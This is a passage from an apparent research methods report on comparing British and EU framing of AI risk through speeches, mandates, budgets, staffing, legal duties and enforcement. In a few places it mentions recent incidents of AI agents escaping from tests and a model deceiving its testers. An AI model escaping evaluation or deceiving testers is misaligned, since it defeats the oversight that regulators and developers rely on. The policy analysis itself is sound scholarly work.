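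Placebo comparisons show how large a gap the method finds when there should be none. A researcher can divide the British speeches of 2026 at random into two halves, measure the distance between them and repeat this a thousand times. If 5 per cent of the splits produce a gap of at least 0.08, a gap of 0.06 between British and EU samples of the same size is not good evidence of a difference. Another placebo uses speeches by the same leaders on a different subject, such as fisheries. If Britain and the EU also seem to converge there, the cause is probably a change in style or in the mix of documents.

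Human validation has to cover each government separately. Suppose 20 per cent of both governments' passages concern catastrophe, and a model wrongly adds 5 per cent of the other passages. If it detects 90 per cent of the true cases in British speeches but only 60 per cent in the Commission's more legalistic prose, it will report shares of 22 and 16 per cent. The gap of 6 points comes entirely from the model's errors. Hand-coding a random sample from each side gives the detection rate, s, and the false-positive rate, f, with which one can correct the reported share, q:

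corrected share = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Both corrected shares are then 20 per cent. The rates may also change over time, so each year needs its own sample.

Some passages will remain ambiguous however good the codebook is. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to find them, then calculating the lowest and highest shares they allow. If 40 of 100 British passages clearly concern catastrophe and 15 are ambiguous, the British share lies between 0.40 and 0.55. If 20 of 100 EU passages clearly concern catastrophe and 10 are ambiguous, the EU share lies between 0.20 and 0.30. The gap between the two shares is then between 0.10 and 0.35.

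Finally, the researcher should repeat the coding with several prompts and at least two models. Nakamura and colleagues found that small changes in the prompt affected most models' labels more when people disagreed about the text. If the gap narrows under some prompts and widens under others, the direction of change is unresolved. The same version of each model should label every year's documents, but a company may update or withdraw a commercial model during the study. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of a model with published weights, and the larger models of this kind performed about as well as commercial ones in the 14 studies. If a newer model replaces an old one, it should code both the 2023 and 2026 documents.

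## Mandates, staff and budgets as evidence

A government can easily add a passage about catastrophe to a speech, but staff and money are scarce. Ministers cannot spend the same pound on testing models for dangerous abilities and on data centres, so a budget shows which risks they will make sacrifices to reduce. A written mandate falls between a speech and a budget, because it is easy to write but can direct officials' work for years.

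Resources can still be misleading evidence, partly because budgets lag behind opinions. In May 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses the AI Security Institute, told Parliament that it planned to spend £60 million on the institute's research and development in 2026–27 (DSIT, 2026). That was 13 per cent less than in the previous year's final budget. Six months later, Burnham was warning of a tipping point. The cut is weak evidence of his views, because it followed from a spending settlement of June 2025, more than a year before he took office.

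Governments can also be worried but fail to hire anyone, or spend money through intelligence agencies that publish few details. Companies sometimes provide funding too, so a researcher who counts only public money can miss the larger contribution. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) allots £100 million to a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and says OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models.

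The method has five steps:

1. List the bodies on each side that deal with AI risk.
2. Code each body's mandate by the risks it names and the powers the body holds.
3. Sort spending and staff by function, such as testing, supervision, standards and promotion.
4. Separate money that ministers have announced from money that officials have spent.
5. Convert the figures to amounts per year.

### Listing bodies and coding mandates

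The list comes first because governments divide the same work differently among their agencies. The EU's AI Office supervises models, but the Commission also gave it units for innovation and robotics. Britain promotes its AI industry mainly through bodies other than the AI Security Institute, including a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million. Britain also has an AI Taskforce, which is separate from the institute but linked to it. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be the taskforce's security adviser. Comparing only the institute and the AI Office would count some of the EU's promotional work and leave out most of Britain's.

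Coders can then apply the five-frame codebook to each mandate. They should use the founding documents where possible, because later summaries are often vague. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, told Parliament that the AI Security Institute's purpose was to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That statement specifies no danger, so coders would put it in the unspecified category.

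The founding paper of November 2023, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The institute would evaluate models for abilities that could help people do harm, for effects on society and for loss of control. The paper said that the institute was not a regulator. The institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had given £100 million earlier that year.

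The European Commission established the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, and the AI Act then gave it a basis in legislation. From the start, the office was meant both to help enforce the Act and to encourage the development and use of trustworthy AI. The Commission's page introducing the law, *AI Act*, similarly describes the Act as both addressing AI's risks and positioning Europe to play a leading role globally.

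Coders should record powers separately from risks, because two bodies may identify the same risk but have very different powers to act on it. The institute has never been able to compel companies to share their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says it relies on developers' goodwill. The AI Office's powers changed on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office would then be able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) adds that the Commission can interview companies' staff. The two bodies' powers therefore moved further apart in the same year that British and EU leaders began to sound alike.

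The table below sets out the main changes.

| Date | AI Security Institute | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Founded in November inside DSIT, with no statute of its own | Did not exist |
| 2024 | Works towards its goal of testing the most advanced systems | Founded in January; in May the Commission plans for more than 140 staff |
| 2025 | Renamed in February; receives £240 million in June's Spending Review | Companies' duties begin in August, but not the power to enforce them |
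| January–July 2026 | £60 million planned for research and development; over 100 technical staff | 36 staff in the unit that evaluates advanced models |
| August–November 2026 | An additional £120 million, over an unstated period; still no power to compel access | Enforcement powers begin; about 40 staff in the safety unit |

The table has no separate budget row for the AI Office because its money is hard to isolate. The Office is part of a larger Commission department, and the programmes that help fund its work also pay for research and industrial support. Researchers should mark its spending on advanced-model risk as "cannot be split" rather than enter zero or a guess.

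### The change of name in 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he gave two explanations of the change that differed in a small but important way.

In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. This implies that the institute's focus had not changed. But in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus" on such issues and that the change brought it into line with public expectations, which suggests that its focus had changed.

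The founding paper supports the second reading, at least on bias. It listed privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the effects on society that the institute would evaluate. These were never the institute's main subject, but they were part of its remit in 2023.

The new remit put weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse first. Kyle created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He also kept loss of control in the remit, but further down. Both documents cite a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

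The EU's list of dangers barely changed between 2024 and July 2026. The introductory text of the 2024 AI Act links the most capable models to weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and discrimination. AsiaOne quotes a similar Commission list from July 2026, which includes "loss of control" and "threats to fundamental rights".

Under the five-frame codebook, the mandates of Britain's 2023 institute and the AI Office both covered loss of control, misuse and rights, giving a Jaccard similarity of 1.00. After the institute was renamed, they shared only two of the three frames, and the similarity fell to 0.67, a divergence caused by the change on the British side. For the AI Office, the calculation covers only its work on advanced models, because its wider role under the Act also involves product safety.

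However, a change in one body's mandate does not necessarily mean that the government's framing has changed. Kyle said that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (checking that systems are trustworthy). A researcher could test this by tracking funding for those programmes after February 2025. An increase would mean that Britain had divided the work differently, while a decrease would mean that the renaming was part of a wider retreat from the rights frame.

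### Sorting the Budget by function

The names of some spending programmes don't show what the money is for. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme at the institute that offers grants of up to £200,000. The grants cover misuse and the failure of critical systems, but the fund is also meant to increase public confidence and AI adoption. The fund belongs under research, with promotion as a secondary purpose.

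The 2026 Budget is harder to classify because the £500 million in the Prime Minister's Office statement of 30 November is for cyber defence and the protection of public services as well as for testing frontier models. Most of the items the Treasury had already announced on 24 October need a category for protection, because they defend the public against attacks and diseases and do not examine AI models.

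| Item | Amount | Function | Share for advanced-model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and standards | Nearly all, but the three functions cannot be split |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Protection: detecting pathogens and developing countermeasures | Cannot be split, because it also covers natural outbreaks |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Protection, with £25 million to support innovators | Cannot be split |
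| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million | Protection | Cannot be split |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Promotion: investing in British companies | None |

None of this money is for supervising AI developers. Britain has other regulators, but the lack of funding for supervision here is consistent with its decision not to pass a general AI law.

If Burnham was counting the same items, his £500 million includes the institute's £120 million and the £130 million for cyber defence. Testing frontier AI would then have received 24 per cent of the total. The remaining £250 million cannot be broken down, but it presumably includes the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and it may include the biosecurity money.

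Journalists who drew the boundary elsewhere got different totals. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at more than £600 million, which would make the institute's share at most 20 per cent. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts it at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies, which would make the share at most 17 per cent. All three totals are legitimate, but a researcher who used one definition for 2026 and another for an earlier year would be measuring the change in definition.

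The Prime Minister's Office figures are also easy to misread. According to its statement, the £500 million comes on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, and the two add up to £700 million. That is close to Koopman's total only by coincidence, because hers includes support for companies in the Budget itself.

Some resources, such as ministers' time, have no price. Burnham's new Cabinet committee on AI will take up some of that time, and his decision to chair it suggests that AI is a priority. But its stated purpose is to unlock AI's opportunities while managing it safely, so coders should record both promotion and oversight. Only its agendas would show how it divides its time, and governments keep those confidential. Burnham also wants the institute to publish details of proposed international standards and offer its expertise to other countries, which may leave the same staff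 less time for testing.

Comparing staff numbers also requires separating technical staff from other staff. The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT 2026). Its website lists policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so its total staff must be larger. The 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit may include lawyers or administrators, so the unit may have fewer than 36 technical evaluators.

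The size of that unit is uncertain. Four days after Stan's article, AsiaOne reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them had joined the unit, it would have had 74 staff. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a late September New York Times report that put the safety unit at only about 40. The recruits may not have arrived or may have joined other units, or the figure of 38 may have described the existing team. Until the Commission publishes a breakdown, about 40 is the safest figure for people in post, and the 38 are best treated as announced but not confirmed.

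### Announced, planned and spent

Ministers announce a sum of public money, a department plans how to use it, Parliament approves a budget, and the accounts later show what officials spent, known as the outturn. Comparing one jurisdiction's announcement with another's outturn will usually overstate the first jurisdiction's spending relative to the other's.

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025 that the institute would receive £240 million, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. According to Highways Magazine, the £2 billion covers the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the institute's money is spread evenly over those years, it comes to £60 million a year, the same amount as in DSIT's plan. The announcement, though it looked large, was therefore consistent with a cut from the £69 million budgeted for 2025–26.

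The 13 per cent cut is provisional. DSIT compared an opening plan for 2026–27 with a final budget for 2025–26, and departments often move money during the year. It described the research figures as context, not firm spending commitments, and had yet to allocate some of its other research money. Actual spending in 2026–27 could still be higher than £60 million.

The Treasury did not say how many years the additional £120 million covers, so the yearly amount is unknown. If the institute received all of it in one year on top of the existing £60 million, that year's funding would be £180 million. Spread over three years, it would bring annual funding to £100 million. Even over ten years, annual funding would be £72 million, which is more than the £69 million of 2025–26 before adjusting for inflation. It is therefore fairly clear that annual funding would rise, but not by how much.

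British financial years run from April to March, while the EU's budget follows the calendar year. Adding a quarter of the 2025–26 figure (£17.25 million) to three-quarters of the 2026–27 figure (£45 million) gives an estimate of about £62 million for the institute's funding in calendar 2026. A researcher would then convert euros to pounds at the average exchange rate for the year and adjust both series for inflation.

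Reorganisations can make figures from different years hard to compare. Burnham has replaced DSIT with a larger department for business, innovation, science and trade. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, told ministers that such a department would take 12 months to set up and asked whether the institute could keep its momentum. The institute's share of its department's budget will probably fall simply because the department is bigger, so its own budget line is a better guide.

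### How the denominator changes the verdict

In the invented example below, government A has a testing institute and government B has a regulator. The amounts are in millions of pounds a year.

| Measure | A, start | B, start | A, end | B, end | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI spending | 500 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 400 to 200 | Convergence |
| Spending on advanced-model risk | 50 | 10 | 100 | 15 | 40 to 85 | Divergence |
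| That risk spending as a share of total AI spending | 10.0% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 1.3% | 8.9 to 8.8 points | Hardly any change |
| Share of the body's staff working on advanced-model risk | 80% | 20% | 70% | 30% | 60 to 40 points | Convergence |

Total AI spending is the worst guide to risk framing, since most of it may go on computers and subsidies. The share of staff working on risk depends too much on how offices are organised. If B moved its promotional staff to another office, that share would jump although nobody had changed jobs. The share of AI spending that goes to advanced-model risk is the closest to a measure of priority, because it compares spending on that risk with the government's other spending on AI. Researchers should also report the amount, since the share can miss an increase. A's spending on advanced-model risk doubled while its share stayed at 10 per cent.

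The real staff figures for 2026 produce a similar reversal. Britain's institute has over 100 technical staff, nearly three times the 36 in the EU's evaluation unit. Britain also leads as a share of each body's staff, because the institute works almost entirely on advanced AI, whereas 36 is only about a quarter of the 140 staff that the Commission planned for the AI Office. But Britain has only about 2 evaluators per 10,000 officials, compared with about 11 in the Commission, because Britain has roughly half a million civil servants and the Commission has about 32,000 staff.

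The last ratio shows that "Britain devotes more people to the problem" and "the EU devotes a larger part of its administration to it" can both be true. It does not prove that the Commission cares five times as much, because British civil servants also run prisons and pay benefits, work that national governments mostly do in the EU. These figures come from one year, so they cannot show convergence, whichever denominator is used.

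### Comparing a testing body with a regulator

The main objection to this method is that the institute and the AI Office do different jobs, and better figures would not remove it. As a regulator, the AI Office can require companies to assess their own models and report the results. The institute lacks that power, so British taxpayers fund work that developers may pay for in the EU. EU officials could therefore be just as worried about loss of control as British ones and still need fewer testers. They would also need lawyers and investigators, whose numbers depend more on the powers in the AI Act than on anyone's view of which danger is worst.

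Because of this objection, the gap between the two budgets should not be read as a gap in concern about risk. The objection is weaker when a body lacks the resources for its own legal role. The New York Times report, as summarised by Uuk, found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Office's role cannot explain why it has too few people to perform that role. The shortage could be due to low priority, slow recruitment or competition from companies that pay more.

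Several comparisons remain valid despite the objection. Mandates can show whether both governments have told their officials to work on the same dangers, even if those officials have different powers. Researchers can also compare how the two bodies' evaluators of advanced models, the staff whose work is most similar, divide their time between weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and threats to rights. If British evaluators spent 40 per cent of their time on loss of control and the EU's spent 10 per cent, the difference would be informative even if one team were three times the size of the other. Neither body publishes such a breakdown, but interviews or job advertisements could provide a rough one.

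Analysts can also compare each body with its own past, which holds most of its legal role constant. This works better for the institute, which has never had regulatory powers, than for the AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The Commission announced its 38 extra staff within weeks of the first incidents of models escaping from tests, but it also had to prepare for enforcement on a date that legislators had fixed two years earlier. Britain had no such deadline when it gave the institute another £120 million in October, so that decision is better evidence of a change in priorities.

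## Comparing legal obligations

Legislation changes more slowly than spending and is harder to reverse, so it is better evidence of what a government is prepared to impose on companies. In Britain, a chancellor can promise the AI Security Institute more money in a speech, but only Parliament can give it the power to demand documents that the EU's AI Office has. Legislation is also harder to compare than spending. The EU's AI Act has 113 articles and no British equivalent, so researchers need to compare something smaller than whole statutes.

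### Dividing a provision into its parts

*A Grammar of Institutions*, published in 1995 by the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom, divides statements about how people should act into five components: the attributes (who acts), the deontic (whether they must, must not or may), the aim (the action), the conditions (when, where and how) and the "or else" (the sanction). A statement with all five is a rule. One without a sanction is a norm, and one with neither a sanction nor a deontic is a shared strategy, which describes what people usually do. Later researchers added the object (who or what receives the action). Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues first tried to apply the grammar to legislation, using two American laws.

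A coder can begin with the words that signal what a law requires, forbids or allows. According to *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), the Act uses "shall" for obligations, "shall not" for prohibitions, and "may" or "is empowered to" for permissions. But counting every "shall" would overstate the number of duties. Article 51, for example, uses "shall" to define a category, without requiring companies to do anything. It states that a model "shall be classified" as having systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models) if it meets certain conditions.

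The example below is the duty to report serious incidents, from Article 55 of the Act. The sanction comes from Article 101.

| Component | Coding |
|---|---|
| Attributes | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk |
| Deontic | Must ("shall") |
| Aim | Keep track of, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
| Object | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
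| Conditions | Without undue delay |
| Or else | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Three per cent of turnover exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. In the grammar, a sanction also needs a second rule that allows somebody to impose it, and Article 101 provides one. Under it, the Commission may fine a provider that has infringed the Act intentionally or negligently, after giving the provider a chance to respond. Because the Commission does not have to impose a fine, coders should treat the figure as a ceiling.

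Providers have had this duty since 2 August 2025, but Article 101 did not apply until 2 August 2026. The duty therefore changed from a norm to a rule after a year, although its wording stayed the same. For each provision, coders should record the dates when legislators adopted it, when it became binding and when breaches first became punishable.

Article 51 determines which companies have the duty. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which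 is above it. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it can change the threshold. If the threshold stays the same while developers use more computing power, the duty will cover more models.

### Density and intensity

Researchers can turn coded provisions into numbers by measuring density and intensity separately, a distinction used in research on environmental policy. Density is the number of policies and instruments in a field, and intensity is how strict those policies are and how much they cover. *Regulatory policy outputs and impacts* (Knill, Schulze and Tosun, 2012) uses this distinction to measure changes in clean air regulations in 24 democracies between 1976 and 2003. *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output* (Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert, 2015) breaks intensity down into features that include a policy's objectives, scope, budget and implementation.

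Even density depends on the unit used to count duties. Article 55 lists four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Splitting the list by main verb gives seven: evaluating the model, assessing risks, mitigating them, tracking incidents, documenting them, reporting them and securing the model. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* treats risk assessment and mitigation as one item. Any of these units will do, but a researcher who split EU law more finely than British law would exaggerate the gap between them.

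*Regulation and its metrics* describes a framework from international law for measuring the intensity of rules. It grades them by obligation (how binding they are), precision, and delegation (how far they empower a body to apply them). The table below gives four provisions illustrative scores from 0 to 2 on each feature. One provision comes from the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, a guide to complying with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

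| Provision | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: report serious incidents "without undue delay" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Code of Practice: report them within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| British data protection law: report a breach of personal data within 72 hours | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| British white paper of 2023: regulators should promote safe AI | 0 | 0 | 1 |

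The British data protection rule scores highest, although it is not about AI and Britain inherited it from the EU. It covers only personal data, so it would not apply if an AI agent escaped from a test and damaged a server without exposing anyone's data. Scope therefore needs its own score. Researchers should report the separate scores as well as any total, because ten duties that score 1 and two that score 5 both add up to 10 but are very different laws.

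### Frontier risk in a law about products and rights

The grammar records what people must do but not why, so a study of framing also has to code the danger behind each provision.

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into levels of risk. EPRS explains that the European Parliament and the Council later added the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Most high-risk duties depend on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants or controlling a machine, but the duties in that chapter's Article 55 depend on how powerful a model is, whatever people use it for. This makes capability itself a reason to regulate, which is a large change in a law built around products and rights.

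Neither Article 55 of the EU AI Act nor the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions loss of control. The definition refers to effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and much of this wording is used in the rest of the Act. Loss of control appears in Recital 110, part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but imposes no duties. The recital mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and says that "international approaches" identified the risk, without specifying which ones. Negotiators agreed the Act's main terms in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, so Britain may have had some influence.

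The Code of Practice gives loss of control more prominence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that providers following the Code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first three also appear in the remit that Britain gave its institute in 2025. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) shows that fundamental rights are among the broader types of risk that signatories must consider, but not among the four that need particular attention.

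Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, which the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter called a voluntary tool. It still has some legal consequences. Under Article 55, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and those that follow neither it nor an official European standard must show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine under Article 101. But signing does not give a provider a presumption of compliance. Only official standards can do that, and according to EPRS the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026.

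Frontier risk entered EU law, but the texts that connect it most clearly with loss of control are a recital and a voluntary code. A researcher who coded only the binding articles would find new duties concerning powerful models but little change in the dangers named, whereas including the Code would show priorities close to those of the British institute. The older frames also survived, since the Act still bans or restricts many uses of AI to protect rights and product safety.

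### Coding British law without an AI statute

Britain has several instruments that a coder could mistake for one another, because all of them concern duties that somebody has imposed or proposed.

| British instrument | Who would have to do what | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White paper principles, 2023 | Regulators should apply five principles, including safety and fairness | Government policy without statutory force |
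| Existing law | Companies and public bodies must obey rules on discrimination, data protection and particular sectors | In force |
| Bill on the most powerful models | Developers would have to meet new requirements | Promised in July 2024 but not introduced |
| Wide-ranging AI bill | Developers would have duties throughout the supply chain, under a single regulator | Recommended by a parliamentary committee in September 2026 |
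| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Operators of essential digital services would have to protect them and report incidents | Introduced in November 2025; apparently not yet law |

The white paper's principles are norms at most. They set out what regulators, rather than developers, should do, and there is no sanction for ignoring them. Ministers expected to introduce a statutory duty for regulators to consider the principles, but have not done so.

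The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers existing British legal rules on discrimination, data protection and the obligations of public bodies, as well as sector-specific requirements. The EU and its members have similar laws, so a researcher should count such laws on both sides or on neither. Adding the Equality Act to Britain's total while counting only the AI Act for the EU would make the two look closer than they are.

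In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government promised a bill, saying it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (Heaton, 2026) reported in September 2026 that ministers had still not introduced one. Two months later, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap. The promised bill is evidence of rhetoric, so it does not count towards legal density.

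Committee reports express the views of parliamentarians and do not bind the government. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September, called for legislation covering the whole AI supply chain and a single regulator able to enforce it. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on inferring people's emotions. The EU's AI Act already bans emotion inference in workplaces and schools, with medical and safety exceptions. Accepting the recommendations would therefore bring British law closer to EU law, particularly in treating AI risk as a matter of rights. *Guardrails for growth*, by contrast, concentrates on frontier models and recent incidents of agents escaping from tests.

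The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains a duty that resembles Article 55. As introduced, it would require data centres, companies that manage other firms' computer systems and various essential services to report serious cyber incidents. They would have to give a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, and could be fined up to £17 million or 4 per cent of turnover for breaking the rules. The aim is similar and the deadlines are tighter, but the attributes are different. An AI developer would have the duty only if it also ran a service the bill covers, and a model that deceived its testers would not normally count as a cyber incident. Burnham mentioned a cyber security bill and an amendment to it in a statement on 30 November 2026, which suggests Parliament had not finished with the legislation. A coder should enter the bill as proposed, with no duties in force.

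### Three ways to treat a missing statute

How a researcher treats absent policies can reverse a finding, as it did in Holzinger's study of environmental policy. A government might do five things about the most capable models: have them evaluated, obtain access to them, require reports of serious incidents, require protection against theft, and have a dangerous model withdrawn.

At the end of 2023, the EU had none of these five obligations in force. Britain had no law on them either, but developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models, and Britain had set up an institute to do the testing. By late 2026, EU law covered all five. Britain still relied on developers' consent for evaluation and access, and had no specific arrangement for the other three.

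| Treatment of Britain's missing statute | Britain and the EU, end of 2023 | Britain and the EU, late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero obligation | 0 and 0 | 0 and 5 | Divergence |
| Missing data | No score and 0 | No score and 5 | No verdict |
| Choice of another instrument | 2 and 0, with none in common | 2 and 5, with 2 in common | Convergence: the Jaccard index rises from 0 to 0.40 |

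The last verdict is less certain than the others. The two now have more in common, but the difference between their totals has grown from 2 to 3. Evaluation and access also depend on the same voluntary arrangement, so a stricter coder might count them as one.

Britain scores zero on legal duties because it imposes none of the five on developers as such, but zero would be the wrong score if the question were whether the government tries to control the risk. "Missing data" should mean that the researcher does not know whether a rule exists. That could apply to the detailed terms on which companies share models with the institute, but not to legislation, since Britain plainly has no statute imposing these duties.

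Coding the absence of binding British law as a choice requires evidence that somebody made one. The evidence for 2023 is good, because the white paper argued that rigid legislation could hold back innovation and proposed principles instead. The case is weaker from July 2024, because ministers said they wanted binding requirements and then failed to introduce them. A researcher can give this later period a separate code, "promised but not introduced", and should then report the verdict under both the zero and the alternative-instrument rules.

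The choice of checklist can also determine the result. *Guardrails for growth* has sections on ten gaps, including access to models, incident reporting and the power to stop dangerous development. Several match provisions of the AI Act. Because the committee was looking for things that Britain lacked, Britain would score close to zero on this list whatever else its law contained. A fairer checklist would come from a source that compares neither side with an ideal, or would combine provisions from both sides' laws.

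### A gap that narrows through delay

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's start dates for high-risk systems but did not change those for general-purpose models.

| Provision | Original start date | Start date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
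| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Suppose the EU has 20 duties for high-risk uses and 10 for general-purpose models, and Britain has no equivalents. Under the original timetable, the gap at the end of 2026 would have been 30 duties. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, which reduces that gap to 10 without any change in Britain. Counting duties by the date of adoption would still give a gap of 30, because the postponed duties remain on the statute book. The gap of 10 is smaller than the timetable would have produced, but the actual gap has not narrowed, because the high-risk duties had never applied. The gap in duties that apply will widen in December 2027 unless the EU postpones the high-risk duties again or Britain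 legislates.

The delay also changes which frame dominates the law in force. In this example, duties on general-purpose models make up all of the total at the end of 2026, rather than the third they would have been without the delay. EU law in force has shifted towards frontier risk because legislators postponed rules framed around products and rights. The new bans work against this shift because they are based on dignity, privacy and the protection of children.

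This postponement is weak evidence that the EU has changed its view of which risks matter. The Omnibus attributes it to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. EPRS supports part of this explanation, reporting that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

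The 16-month postponement can, however, exempt some products for much longer. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling units of the same type without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus also changed intensity without changing density. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI. Companies must now "take measures to support" that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. A count would show one duty both before and after the change. Coders who recorded the Omnibus simply as "deregulation" would also miss that it strengthened enforcement elsewhere, by giving the AI Office powers to inspect the premises of some companies and impose daily penalties.

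Dates should come from the legal text. EPRS says the Council and the Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 29 May, while Raposo says the Parliament adopted it in June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Legislation passes through several votes, so each date can be correct for a different step, but a comparison has to use the same step for both sides.

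### Signing, ratifying and implementing

That rule is especially important for treaties. On 5 September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Britain and the EU both signed it that day. A coder who entered "joined" for each would record perfect agreement, although neither had yet accepted the convention's obligations.

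Signing the convention expresses an intention to join, but a signatory agrees to be bound only when it later ratifies. Before ratifying a treaty, the British government must normally lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The Council of the EU needs the European Parliament's consent to conclude the convention. The convention binds nobody until five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. Implementation means putting domestic measures in place. Researchers should record each stage separately, using the Council of Europe's treaty register for signature and ratification dates and domestic law for implementation dates.

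A party may have laws that satisfy the convention before it signs. The AI Act had been in force for five weeks when the EU signed, so any provisions in it that satisfy the convention cannot be a result of signing. Parties can also implement the convention differently. For private companies, each party may either apply the convention's obligations directly or take other appropriate measures. The EU could rely on the AI Act and Britain on existing law and guidance, and both might comply while their statutory duties differed as much as before.

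The convention is also evidence about rights more than about catastrophe. Britain signed it five months before Kyle told Parliament that the AI Security Institute's work did not centre on bias, so the signature alone would have been a poor guide to what British officials did next.

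## Counting enforcement and other regulatory practice

In 1910 the American legal scholar Roscoe Pound distinguished "law in books" from "law in action". Officials decide which companies to question, how hard to press them and when to drop a case, so the same rule can be strict in one country and have almost no effect in another. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents existed mainly in books for its first year, when it carried no sanction. By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute tests models without a statutory right to do so, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models.

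Researchers can compare how regulators apply the law by listing each action they take toward companies and placing it on a scale.

### A scale of six steps

The scale below runs from advice to punishment. The British column includes Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, and the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law.

| Step | Action | EU, for general-purpose models | Britain |
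|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guidance | Guidelines and the Code of Practice | Guidance from Ofcom, the Commissioner or the institute |
| 2 | Information request | Article 91 of the AI Act | Information notices from Ofcom or the Commissioner |
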